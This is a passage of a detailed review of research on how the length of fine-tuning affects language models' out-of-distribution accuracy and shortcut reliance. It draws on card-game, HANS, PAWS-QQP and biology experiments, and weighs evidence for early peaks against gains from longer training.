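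For the cards 1, 3, K and 6, the king is worth 10 under the training rule, and a correct answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24. Under the test rule, the king is worth 13, and a correct answer is (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24. A model that reads the rule and can do the arithmetic should solve both.

The model first learned the required answer format. At checkpoint 10, four-fifths of its attempted steps broke that format, but by checkpoint 30 fewer than 1% did. Jin and colleagues consider this stage complete by checkpoint 50 and attribute the later gains to better arithmetic. Llama's out-of-distribution accuracy rose from zero at checkpoint 10 to 12.4% at checkpoint 50 and peaked at 17.5% at checkpoint 140. It then declined for most of the run, which ended at checkpoint 1,100.

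During this decline, in-distribution loss and accuracy, measured on held-out games with the old rule, kept improving. In another run, in-distribution accuracy rose from 24.8% at checkpoint 100 to 76.1% at checkpoint 1,200, while out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 16.2% to 4.7%. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model gets worse on new examples of the task it is training on. Someone who chose a checkpoint by its validation loss would have picked a late one.

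In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an earlier paper by Jin, Lv and colleagues (August 2025), Llama's out-of-distribution accuracy fell from a peak of 17.52% at an intermediate checkpoint to 8.97% at the end of supervised fine-tuning, and Qwen's fell from 19.67% to 17.09%. The paper has the same first author, game and two models as the later one, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

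The test has only 234 problems, so a score near 17% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain Llama's fall from 41 correct answers to 21, but it could easily explain Qwen's fall from 46 to 40. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates any peak. Llama's accuracy fluctuated between 13.3% and 17.5% from checkpoint 60 to checkpoint 150 with no clear trend, so it probably reached a plateau there rather than a sharp peak at 140.

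A longer series of Qwen checkpoints shows a similarly uneven decline. Accuracy was 19.7% at checkpoint 100, 12.0% at 900, 18.0% at 1,300 and 12.8% at 1,600. The later scores are lower on the whole, but a comparison of only two checkpoints could show a rise or a fall, depending on which two are chosen.

Jin and colleagues also found that out-of-distribution accuracy peaked and then fell on two other tasks. In one, the model learned to navigate with compass directions and was tested on using left and right. In the other, it learned to compute the rank of a matrix and was tested on computing a determinant. The peak did not always come early; on one of these tasks, Qwen did best at checkpoint 650 of a run that ended at 800.

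### What reinforcement learning recovers

So far, fine-tuning has meant supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Chu and colleagues had used the same card game to argue that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes".

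Jin and colleagues object that this conclusion depends on one late checkpoint. They reproduced the original comparison and agree that reinforcement learning improves on the supervised model it starts from. But they always found an earlier checkpoint in the supervised run with better out-of-distribution accuracy than the model had after reinforcement learning. They argue that the model first gains and then loses out-of-distribution ability during supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning mostly restores what was lost.

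In the August 2025 figures, reinforcement learning raised Llama from 21 correct answers to 36, recovering about three-quarters of the loss, and returned Qwen to its peak of 46.

The recovery works only when reinforcement learning starts from certain checkpoints, which for Llama were those between 420 and 1,200. Jin and colleagues explain that the method depends on the contrast between good and bad answers, and a model that fails or solves nearly every problem produces too few of one kind. They estimate that it works best when the model already solves 40% to 80% of the in-distribution problems.

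That estimate does not fully hold for Qwen, for which they used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Reinforcement learning raised out-of-distribution accuracy from every starting checkpoint they tried between 400 and 1,100, where in-distribution accuracy ran from 32% to 57%, and lowered it from every earlier or later one. At checkpoint 1,200, the model solved 61% of in-distribution problems, which is well inside the estimated window, but reinforcement learning cut its out-of-distribution accuracy from 17.5% to 12.0%.

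The Qwen results also show why the early peak is a poor standard for judging the later model. At the peak, checkpoint 100, Qwen had 19.7% out-of-distribution accuracy but solved only 20.1% of the in-distribution problems. Reinforcement learning from checkpoint 800 produced a model that matched the peak's out-of-distribution accuracy and solved 47.7% of the in-distribution problems, more than twice as many.

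To test whether the pattern holds outside such games, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 models on Open-R1, a public collection of worked mathematical reasoning, then trained them with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The in-distribution score in the table averages six maths benchmarks, where a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The out-of-distribution score averages six benchmarks covering science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness.

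| Model | Stage | In-distribution average | Out-of-distribution average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Best out-of-distribution checkpoint | 59.68 | 55.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | End of supervised fine-tuning | 62.47 | 51.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | After reinforcement learning | 62.87 | 54.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Best out-of-distribution checkpoint | 48.45 | 46.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | End of supervised fine-tuning | 51.04 | 41.98 |
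| Qwen-2.5-3B | After reinforcement learning | 50.82 | 43.57 |

In these results, out-of-distribution performance was highest before fine-tuning and fell from there, much as Utama and colleagues found on HANS. The scores in the "best" rows match the ones Jin and colleagues list elsewhere for the models before any fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues present this as the same pattern as on the card game, but there performance peaked partway through fine-tuning.

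Reinforcement learning on maths recovered 85% of the loss in average score for the 7B model and 36% for the 3B model. The individual benchmarks suggest that it improved other abilities more than it restored the lost ones. The 7B model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 61.4 to 52.1 during supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 52.3. Most of the improvement in the average came from other tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the score fell from 67.1 to 65.7 and then rose to 71.4, higher than before fine-tuning.

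### Peaks in biological reasoning

The most recent evidence for an early peak comes from *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (June 2026). Fesser, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 100 models on questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. Each model joins a language model, usually Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion weights, to a second model pretrained on biological data. The researchers varied the length of supervised fine-tuning from 1 to 32 epochs.

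In the DNA task, the model must work out how a genetic variant leads to a disease. The out-of-distribution questions concern networks of interacting molecules that do not appear in the training data. The 1.7B model's in-distribution accuracy rose from about 0.68 after one epoch to about 0.90 by 16 epochs. Its out-of-distribution accuracy peaked at around 0.73 after two to four epochs and fell to about 0.68 by 32 epochs.

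The RNA task asks which of five genes is the most promising drug target for a disease, and the out-of-distribution test uses a disease absent from training. Fesser and colleagues report a larger fall on this test, about 18 percentage points from the peak. They averaged the DNA and RNA results over three runs with different random seeds, so the evidence for these declines is stronger than a single run on 234 problems would provide.

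More training raised out-of-distribution scores on the protein task when it used new examples. With training held to a single epoch, increasing the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000 doubled the smaller model's score from 0.11 to 0.22 and raised the larger model's from about 0.24 to just above 0.30. Both scores leveled off but did not fall. Repeating the same examples for more epochs, however, eventually lowered the score on this task too.

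Utama and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger sample did more harm than extra epochs. The two results are compatible if the effect of adding examples depends on their content. More protein data covers more proteins, so it adds a wider range of evidence rather than more support for a shortcut. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

### Runs without a lasting decline

Out-of-distribution accuracy does not always fall. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) reported that it stays fairly stable in image models. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, whose architecture is similar to BERT's, on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested it on other styles throughout the run. They used full fine-tuning and six methods that train only a small number of weights. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose, levelled off below in-distribution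 accuracy and then stayed close to its plateau. Both accuracies declined slightly after the model had converged, which the researchers attributed to ordinary overfitting.

This result conflicts less than it seems to with the work on effective robustness, because Li and colleagues measured raw accuracy and did not compare it with a trend fitted to other models. A model whose out-of-distribution accuracy holds steady could still be losing effective robustness if its in-distribution accuracy is rising. Their finding is still evidence against the idea that fine-tuning inevitably lowers raw out-of-distribution accuracy.

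The same study found a clear early peak in adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on pictures that an attacker has altered very slightly to cause mistakes. On a dataset of 256 object categories, robustness reached about 25% at around step 400 and fell to about 10% by convergence. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's growing use of features that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to change. If they are right, a model can come to rely more on fragile features during fine-tuning without a corresponding drop in accuracy on new styles of picture.

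In some language models, out-of-distribution accuracy instead falls early and recovers later. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 20,480 maths problems with long written-out reasoning. After one epoch, maths scores had improved a great deal, but instruction following was worse than before fine-tuning. When they trained for eight epochs (640 steps), scores in coding, science and instruction following dipped early, then recovered and ended above where they started.

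| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning (%) | After eight epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.5 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 64.2 | 68.9 |

At the low point, the model wrote very long answers that kept pursuing unproductive lines of reasoning. The answers became shorter as the scores recovered, so part of the dip may reflect a half-learned way of answering rather than a loss of knowledge. An evaluation after one epoch would have led to the wrong conclusion about how the scores would change with further training.

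Training for too long can still lower scores in this setting, but the effect depends on the learning rate as well as the number of epochs. When Ren and colleagues doubled the run to 16 epochs and let the learning rate decay as usual, scores held steady or continued to improve. With a constant learning rate, some out-of-distribution scores fell late in the run. With a constant rate twice as high, nearly all scores fell, including those for maths.

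Repetition was not harmful in itself either. Eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science benchmark, while one pass over about 20,000 gave 46.8%, both using 640 steps and batches of 32. A single pass may be too little to learn long reasoning, which is difficult to imitate.

These gains are harder to reconcile with the losses that Jin and colleagues found after fine-tuning on Open-R1, because Ren and colleagues took their maths problems from the same source. Model quality is one plausible reason for the difference, since Ren and colleagues report that weaker models gained little from the same training data and sometimes got worse, even at maths. The quality of the solutions also matters. When Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model on lower-quality maths solutions without long reasoning, its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 52.8% and its coding score from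 37.5% to 20.4%.

### Telling a shortcut from other causes

A model's total accuracy on out-of-distribution data may fall because it has forgotten a skill, such as how to follow an unfamiliar instruction. It may also fall because the model has learned a rule that was correct throughout training but is wrong in the test, or because it has come to rely on a shortcut.

In the card game, a fixed rule and a shortcut are hard to tell apart even in principle. Every training prompt stated that face cards count as 10, so a model could ignore that sentence without doing worse in training. Always counting a king as 10 is a shortcut if the task is to follow whatever rule the prompt states. But if the task is the game in which face cards always count as 10, the model has learned it correctly and the test uses a different game. HANS does not have this ambiguity, since entailment means the same thing there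 as in MNLI.

Jin and colleagues call the decline forgetting, but their evidence on its cause is mixed. Out-of-distribution loss began to rise after checkpoint 50, well before accuracy fell. They attribute this to the model failing more often to read face cards as 11, 12 and 13, while getting better at the arithmetic when it did read them correctly. That would mean the model was relying more on a shortcut while its overall score still improved. Yet in their error log, the share of steps with wrong numbers dropped from 20.6% at checkpoint 30 to 2.9% at checkpoint 150. The log also ends at checkpoint 150, before most of the decline.

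They also looked for the cause in the weights. A weight matrix can be split into a set of directions and a set of strengths, and fine-tuning changed the directions far more than the strengths. Restoring the peak checkpoint's directions in the first ten or last five layers of the final Llama model recovered some of its out-of-distribution accuracy, but the same procedure did little for Qwen. In a separate experiment that kept training from changing the main directions, out-of-distribution accuracy averaged 8.5% over the last five checkpoints, compared with 5.7% under ordinary training, and in-distribution accuracy was no lower. As with the penalty that Utama and colleagues used, this improvement doesn't show whether the ordinarily trained model had lost a skill or adopted a shortcut.

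A better test would distinguish a model that ignores the stated rule from one that can no longer do the arithmetic. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) built one for the same card game in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. Their prompt states a new rule, but the program scores the answer by the old one. A model that ignores the stated rule should do as well on this "fake" test as in training, while a model that follows the rule or has lost the ability to play should fail.

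Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were fine-tuned on 10,000 games, first with the usual fixed rule and then with face-card values that varied from prompt to prompt. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and training | Training rule | J, Q, K = 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed rule | 71 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Llama, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen, fixed rule | 61 | 23 | 6 | 1 |
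| Qwen, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 7 | 0 |

After training with a fixed rule, Llama never succeeded when face cards counted as 5, but it solved 68% of the same kind of problem when the program accepted the old values. This is strong evidence that it could still play the game and was ignoring the prompt. Qwen's failure must have a different cause, since it almost never gave an answer that was right under the old rule. However, Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average over all the tests except the fake one, and this choice favours checkpoints from before a collapse.

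Jin and colleagues used the values 11, 12 and 13, so the column for those values matters for interpreting their work. Varied training almost solved the problem of the changed rule, but success with these values stayed at 6% or 7%. The training games contain no numbers above 10, and both models also did very badly when the cards included numbers from 14 to 19. So a low score on this version of the game can come from unfamiliar arithmetic as well as from ignoring the rule, and a change in the score could come from either.

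Lin and colleagues also tracked their models during training and found that accuracy under a new rule usually rose briefly, then collapsed to near zero. The share of answers that followed the stated rule started high and dropped quickly. For Llama, success on the fake test rose along with in-distribution accuracy. These results are the best evidence that an early peak in out-of-distribution accuracy can come from growing reliance on a shortcut. The model first learns to play the game, which helps under any rule, and then stops using the part of the prompt that never changes during training.

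The same behaviour appeared in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models learned to answer with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". When a prompt told them to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead, both scored zero. When the program still accepted the old words under that prompt, Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, so Qwen did ignore the prompt in this game.

The image and biology studies have no equivalent of the fake test, so we can't confidently attribute their declines to a shortcut. Fesser and colleagues acknowledge that scoring only final answers does not fully separate real biological reasoning from shortcut strategies. A new disease may instead require knowledge the model never had, and extra epochs on other diseases may make it overconfident in the wrong mechanism.

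For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues removed the shortcut without shortening training. They replaced the four action words with random words in each training example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. Success with numbered actions rose from zero to 89% for Qwen and 91% for Llama, and success on the fake test fell to zero. They also tried keeping the model close to its pretrained state, as Utama and colleagues had done, which helped, but less than varying the prompts.

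## The case that longer fine-tuning reduces shortcut reliance

Utama and colleagues fine-tuned on small samples with few or no counterexamples to the word-overlap rule. The full MNLI and QQP training sets each include a few hundred clear counterexamples. Tu and colleagues (2020) and Bandel and colleagues (2022) trained on the full sets and found that reliance on word overlap falls as fine-tuning continues. Their largest models had about 355 million weights, so both studies are dated by the standards of late 2026. Later researchers have confirmed some of their results and challenged others.

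### Gains after ordinary accuracy levels off

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on MNLI and QQP for 20 epochs, with a new classifier head, a learning rate of 0.00002 and five random seeds. After each epoch, they measured accuracy on ordinary development data and on HANS for the MNLI models or PAWS-QQP for the QQP models.

Accuracy on ordinary test data levelled off around the third epoch, when many researchers would have stopped fine-tuning, but accuracy on HANS and PAWS-QQP kept rising until about the tenth. The reported improvement of more than 30% is presumably relative, since a 30-point rise from chance would have taken HANS accuracy to 80%, and the BERT-base models averaged 62.5%.

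They ran the same experiment on larger models and on a BERT model without pretraining. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, at the checkpoint with the best ordinary accuracy in each run.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
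| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

McCoy and colleagues had reported 84.0% accuracy on MNLI and 53.8% on HANS for a BERT-base model trained for fewer epochs. The longer runs scored half a point higher on MNLI and almost nine points higher on HANS.

Long training did not help the model without pretraining, which ended at chance accuracy on HANS. It scored higher than the pretrained BERT-base on PAWS-QQP, but this is weak evidence that it relies less on shortcuts, because a model can raise its accuracy there just by answering "paraphrase" less often.

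### Why counterexamples take longer to learn

MNLI has 727 non-entailment pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, about one pair in 540. QQP has 247 non-paraphrase pairs in which both sentences use exactly the same words, about one in 1,470. Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models become more robust by generalising from these rare pairs, and that this takes many epochs.

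The delay makes sense because the training loss is an average over all examples. As an invented example, suppose that early in training the loss is 0.6 on a typical MNLI pair and 3.0 on each of the 727 counterexamples. The counterexamples make up less than 1% of the total loss, so the weights change mainly to fit the other pairs. If the loss on a typical pair later drops to 0.01 while the counterexamples stay at 3.0, they make up more than a third of the total. A rare group can therefore start to influence training only after the model has learned almost everything else.

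The loss and accuracy curves fit this account. For this part of the study, Tu and colleagues counted every non-entailment pair with at least 80% overlap as a counterexample. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average loss. Accuracy on similar pairs in the development data rose until about epoch 10, whereas average accuracy stopped rising around epoch 5. The model had not trained on the development pairs, so it was learning something more general than the answers to particular examples.

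To test whether the counterexamples were necessary, they sorted MNLI's non-entailment pairs by overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. HANS accuracy fell significantly for every model. After they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples left HANS accuracy unchanged, so the smaller training set did not cause the drop.

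However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 with complete overlap. A smaller removal experiment on QQP better isolates the clearest counterexamples. BERT-base reached 45.9% on PAWS-QQP after training on QQP, MNLI, SNLI and HANS, compared with 36.1% after training on QQP alone. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP, 0.06% of its data, cut the score to 38.2% and eliminated most of the benefit of the extra datasets. Removing 228 random examples cut it only to 44.3%. Accuracy on QQP itself stayed at 91.3% in both cases.

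These experiments are strong evidence that the models need counterexamples, but less direct evidence about training length, because they give only one score for each reduced dataset. A plot of HANS accuracy by epoch for models trained without the counterexamples would show whether later epochs still help.

### One epoch against six

Bandel and colleagues compared checkpoints after one and six epochs. They fine-tuned each model six times with different seeds, mostly using two learning rates, and reported medians. For MNLI models they used only the lexical-overlap part of HANS, which has 10,000 pairs, half of them consistent with the heuristic.

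Each cell in the table gives the figure after one epoch and then after six. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the mean of the consistent and inconsistent accuracies.

| Model | MNLI (%) | Consistent (%) | Inconsistent (%) | Gap (points) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.8 → 84.5 | 97.3 → 62.0 | 3.6 → 43.5 | 93.7 → 18.5 | 50.5 → 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 84.9 → 85.8 | 91.1 → 82.6 | 27.6 → 68.0 | 63.5 → 14.6 | 59.4 → 75.3 |
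| RoBERTa-base | 85.9 → 87.1 | 99.4 → 98.0 | 9.7 → 76.8 | 89.7 → 21.2 | 54.6 → 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 → 89.3 | 99.8 → 99.6 | 81.4 → 92.4 | 18.4 → 7.2 | 90.6 → 96.0 |

The paper lists RoBERTa-large's final gap as 4.2, but the two accuracies, 99.6 and 92.4, differ by 7.2. The 4.2 is probably a mistake, because the other gaps in the table all match their accuracies, and the overall accuracy of 96% given in the text for this model fits 99.6 and 92.4.

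MNLI accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points in each of the four models, while the heuristic gap fell by 11 to 75 points. Bandel and colleagues conclude that models tend to use the overlap heuristic early in training and stop using it later.

The learning rate may have contributed to the change. It rose during the first 6% of steps and then fell linearly until the end of the sixth epoch, so after one epoch it was still almost 90% of its peak. In a run planned to last one epoch, it would have ended near zero, which gives the weights a chance to settle. The table therefore compares an unfinished model with a finished one, and a model from such a run might have done better than the early checkpoint.

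### When a smaller gap means a better model

The gap fell sharply in both base models, but the means show that it fell for different reasons. The means are approximate because the two medians used to calculate each one may come from different runs.

After one epoch, BERT-base answered "entailment" for 97.3% of the pairs where that was right and 96.4% of the pairs where it was wrong. After six epochs, those figures were 62.0% and 56.5%. The gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pairs therefore fell from 93.7 points to 18.5. But a model that ignored the sentences and answered "entailment" at random 59% of the time would have a gap of about 18 points. The change came mostly from BERT-base favouring "entailment" less, and it hardly got better at telling the pairs apart.

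RoBERTa-base did learn the distinction. After six epochs it predicted "entailment" for 98.0% of the true entailments and only 23.2% of the other pairs, and its mean rose by almost 33 points. BERT-large was between these two cases, with a gain of 16 points.

Bandel and colleagues' appendix on smaller versions of BERT shows how misleading the gap can be. In BERT-mini, which has 11 million weights, the gap fell from 91.3 to 28.4 points while the mean stayed at about 49.5%. Some figures in the appendix may have been swapped between this model and BERT-medium, since the printed changes don't match the rows. But both models' means are between 49% and 52.3% at both checkpoints, so neither can have learned much about word order.

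BERT-base can learn the distinction, since it averaged 75.8% on the same part of HANS in the longer runs by Tu and colleagues. Six epochs may have been too few, and results also vary widely between seeds. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports accuracies from 5% to 55% on the inconsistent lexical-overlap examples.

### Weaker effects on paraphrases and questions

Bandel and colleagues tested RoBERTa and ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot words that another model has replaced, on paraphrases. The table again gives the figures after one and six epochs, with the means added.

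| Model | QQP (%) | Consistent (%) | Inconsistent (%) | Gap (points) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 89.4 → 91.6 | 93.7 → 90.1 | 9.3 → 21.9 | 84.4 → 68.2 | 51.5 → 56.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 → 91.9 | 95.0 → 94.8 | 19.0 → 23.9 | 76.0 → 70.9 | 57.0 → 59.4 |
| ELECTRA-base | 90.0 → 91.8 | 89.3 → 89.5 | 17.5 → 35.1 | 71.8 → 54.4 | 53.4 → 62.3 |
| ELECTRA-large | 90.8 → 92.5 | 98.4 → 93.7 | 23.9 → 42.0 | 74.5 → 51.7 | 61.2 → 67.9 |

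The gaps shrank much less than on HANS, and even the best model got most of the inconsistent pairs wrong. But all four means rose, and accuracy on the consistent pairs fell by less than five points. These models learned something about word order, whereas most of BERT-base's change on HANS was a shift in how often it predicted each label.

Tu and colleagues suggest that results on the two tests differ because a model needs more counterexamples to learn the PAWS-QQP pattern than the HANS pattern, yet QQP has fewer of them than MNLI. They fine-tuned models directly on up to 11,990 examples from either HANS or PAWS-QQP. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS-QQP. HANS comes from a small number of templates, and its sentences average 9.2 words. PAWS-QQP sentences average 20.7 words and have more complex grammar.

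The third task was to decide whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The shortcut is to call a question answerable if its words appear in the passage. Bandel and colleagues trained on SQuAD 2.0, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and built a diagnostic set called ALSQA by having people reword questions to share more words with the passage. One question is what vehicle category Chrysler changed to in 1977. The passage mentions Chrysler, vehicle categories and 1977, but doesn't contain the answer.

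Longer training made almost no difference on this task. The gap went from 58.1 to 57.1 points in ELECTRA-small, from 37.1 to 35.9 in ELECTRA-base and from 18.1 to 18.8 in ELECTRA-large. The set has only 365 questions, so changes of about one point could be due to chance.

They suggest that ELECTRA-large may have stopped relying on the heuristic before the first checkpoint. Halfway through the first epoch, its gap was 3.7 points higher than at the end of training, though its ordinary accuracy was only 1.1 points below the one-epoch figure. This is possible, but the change in the gap is small and was measured on a small test. When they trained models to pick out the answer itself, ELECTRA's gaps fell by 5 to 16 points over the later epochs, while those of the two RoBERTa models rose slightly.

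### Model size and rare text

Larger models usually had smaller gaps at the same stage of training. After one epoch, RoBERTa-large already did better on HANS than RoBERTa-base did after six. Bandel and colleagues attribute this advantage to pretraining. They speculate that it leaves larger models better at handling rare kinds of text, and that this helps them learn from rare counterexamples during fine-tuning.

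To test the first part of this idea, they collected 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles and ranked them by the probability a group of GPT-2 models assigned them. They then measured perplexity on the most and least probable fifths. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts words better.

| Models compared | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base → BERT-large | 2.5 → 2.4 | 11.2 → 9.5 |
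| RoBERTa-base → RoBERTa-large | 2.4 → 2.2 | 14.1 → 9.4 |

The larger models were only 4% to 8% better on probable sentences but 15% to 33% better on improbable ones. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. The wording of an improbable sentence is itself unusual, but a counterexample can be an ordinary sentence pair with an unusual combination of overlap and label. The test also compares models of different sizes before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show why the same model improves between its first and sixth epochs.

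Bandel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only lexical overlap and a small sample of models, and they don't claim that longer training helps in general. They did most of the work two years before publishing it, and they note that even by 2022 standards the models could have been larger and the runs longer.

### Later attempts to repeat the result

*Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) presents the most direct challenge to this claim. It compares BERT-base and RoBERTa-base after 3 and 20 epochs of fine-tuning on MNLI. BERT's accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 65.8% on HANS and from 29.3% to 32.6% on the inconsistent examples. RoBERTa's went from 73.3% to 73.0% on HANS and stayed at 48.2% on the inconsistent examples. With three seeds and standard deviations of about two points or more, even BERT's improvement could be due to chance.

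This result fits the comparison of one epoch with six if most of the improvement comes between the first and third epochs. It is harder to reconcile with the curves from Tu and colleagues, which kept rising until about the tenth epoch.

Scores after three epochs also differ widely between research groups. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reports 52% on HANS for BERT-base, averaged over ten runs, 12 points below the figure from Rajaee and colleagues. That difference is larger than the nine-point gain of the 20-epoch models over the earlier result from McCoy and colleagues. So comparing a long run from one paper with a short run from another is poor evidence for the effect of extra epochs. Curves from a single run are much better evidence, because the software, data and starting weights stay the same.

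The 2025 paper supports the original finding. Its three-epoch model answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS examples, and training for more than ten epochs improved performance on HANS in all its fine-tuning experiments, including those that replaced or supplemented the sentences with diagrams of their meaning. But the paper mentions the longer runs in only one sentence and gives no figures for them, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning the distinction and how much from just answering "entailment" less often.

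Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, also reproduced the late rise in BERT and looked inside the model for its cause. To test whether a part of the network that uses word order gradually replaces a part that uses overlap, they removed attention heads, the components that pass information between words, while trying to preserve the full model's answers. They repeated this with different random seeds and compared which heads remained.

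Nine heads remained in every reduced network, including networks that failed almost completely on the inconsistent HANS examples. Four of these heads connect words that appear in both sentences, which a model must do to detect overlap. The nine heads were already in place at the checkpoint just before HANS accuracy began to rise. As accuracy rose, the model needed more heads to reproduce its HANS performance, but no more to reproduce its MNLI performance.

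Disabling three of these heads cut accuracy on pairs with a swapped subject and object from 86.7% to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell by just 2.9 points. If the heads only supported the shortcut, disabling them should have made the model more robust. It seems that this model still detects overlap after it abandons the heuristic, and that it learns during later training to combine overlap with information about word order.

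Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, a small decoder, but late in training its accuracy on true entailments fell slightly. They warn that models with 7 billion or more weights may behave differently.

Recent studies of models of that size support longer training in some settings, but they did not test a known shortcut. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for 50 epochs on household tasks in a simulated environment. Success on both familiar tasks and harder, unfamiliar ones could keep improving long after validation loss began to rise, though it dropped sharply late in some runs. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that training for a fixed number of epochs often ends before a model has learned rare or complex examples. Adding epochs only while validation performance improved raised Qwen-7B's accuracy on poorly learned tasks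 from 88.2% to 90.1%.

Improvement on HANS also may not carry over to other tests. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, 2025) tested OPT and OLMo 2 in few-shot runs and found no consistent relationship between scores on different out-of-distribution sets after controlling for in-distribution accuracy.

### Further training on forgettable examples

If extra epochs help because a model needs more time on rare, difficult examples, training further on only those examples should be more efficient. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues tested this in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2021), without specifying the shortcut in advance.

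They call an example forgettable if a model labels it correctly at some point in training and incorrectly later, or never labels it correctly. They trained a simple model that averages the word vectors in each sentence and ignores word order. Over five epochs, they used it to find 63,390 forgettable examples in MNLI, about 16% of the training set.

Among the forgettable examples, the usual link between word overlap and entailment is reversed. Overlap here is the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It averages 0.33 for entailments and 0.22 for other pairs in all of MNLI, but 0.26 for entailments and 0.30 for other pairs among the forgettable examples.

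They fine-tuned BERT-base for three epochs on the full training set, then for three more on the forgettable examples at a lower learning rate. As a control, they gave another MNLI model the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen examples.

| Training | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | QQP (%) | PAWS-QQP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set only | 84.4 | 62.9 | 90.9 | 34.5 |
| Then forgettable examples | 83.1 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 48.8 |
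| Then random examples | 84.3 | 63.6 | – | – |

On MNLI, an extra phase of training on forgettable examples improved HANS accuracy by 7.6 points, even though it processed fewer examples than half an epoch of ordinary training. Random examples added only 0.7 points. Rajaee and colleagues found a similar advantage when they compared the method directly with longer training. BERT's HANS accuracy rose from 63.9% to 73.8% with forgettable examples, and to 65.8% with 20 ordinary epochs.

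Only part of this improvement comes from answering "entailment" less often. In the runs by Rajaee and colleagues, accuracy on the inconsistent examples rose by 26.6 points, while accuracy on the consistent ones fell by only 6.7. The rise on PAWS-QQP from 34.5% to 48.8% is harder to interpret. A model that never answered "paraphrase" would score about 72%, so the rise could come largely from giving that answer less often.

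Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also found that BERT could already separate HANS entailments from the other pairs after ordinary fine-tuning, but only with a very high cut-off for answering "entailment". After the extra phase, the usual cut-off of 0.5 worked best, so part of the gain came from better-adjusted probabilities. The means calculated above for BERT-base may therefore understate its ability, since a model can score near 50% at the usual cut-off and still have some ability to tell the pairs apart.

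The forgettable examples were a poor substitute for the full dataset. A BERT model trained on them alone reached 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS, while one trained on a random sample of the same size reached 79.9% and 51.8%. The forgettable examples were most useful to a model that had already learned the task.

It is less clear which of the forgettable examples produce the gain. Rajaee and colleagues removed all 6,350 non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap before the second phase, and HANS accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 72.3% for BERT and from 78.9% to 78.4% for RoBERTa. They conclude that counterexamples are not the main reason the method works.

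The overall scores understate the effect of removing these pairs. On the inconsistent examples, BERT lost 4.8 of the 26.6 points it had gained from the second phase, and RoBERTa lost 8.9 of 21.5. Both models had already seen the removed pairs during their first three epochs on the full dataset. The result therefore suggests that the second phase can help without repeating the counterexamples, but it doesn't show whether the second phase would help a model that had never seen them.

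## What decides the direction: counterexamples in the training data

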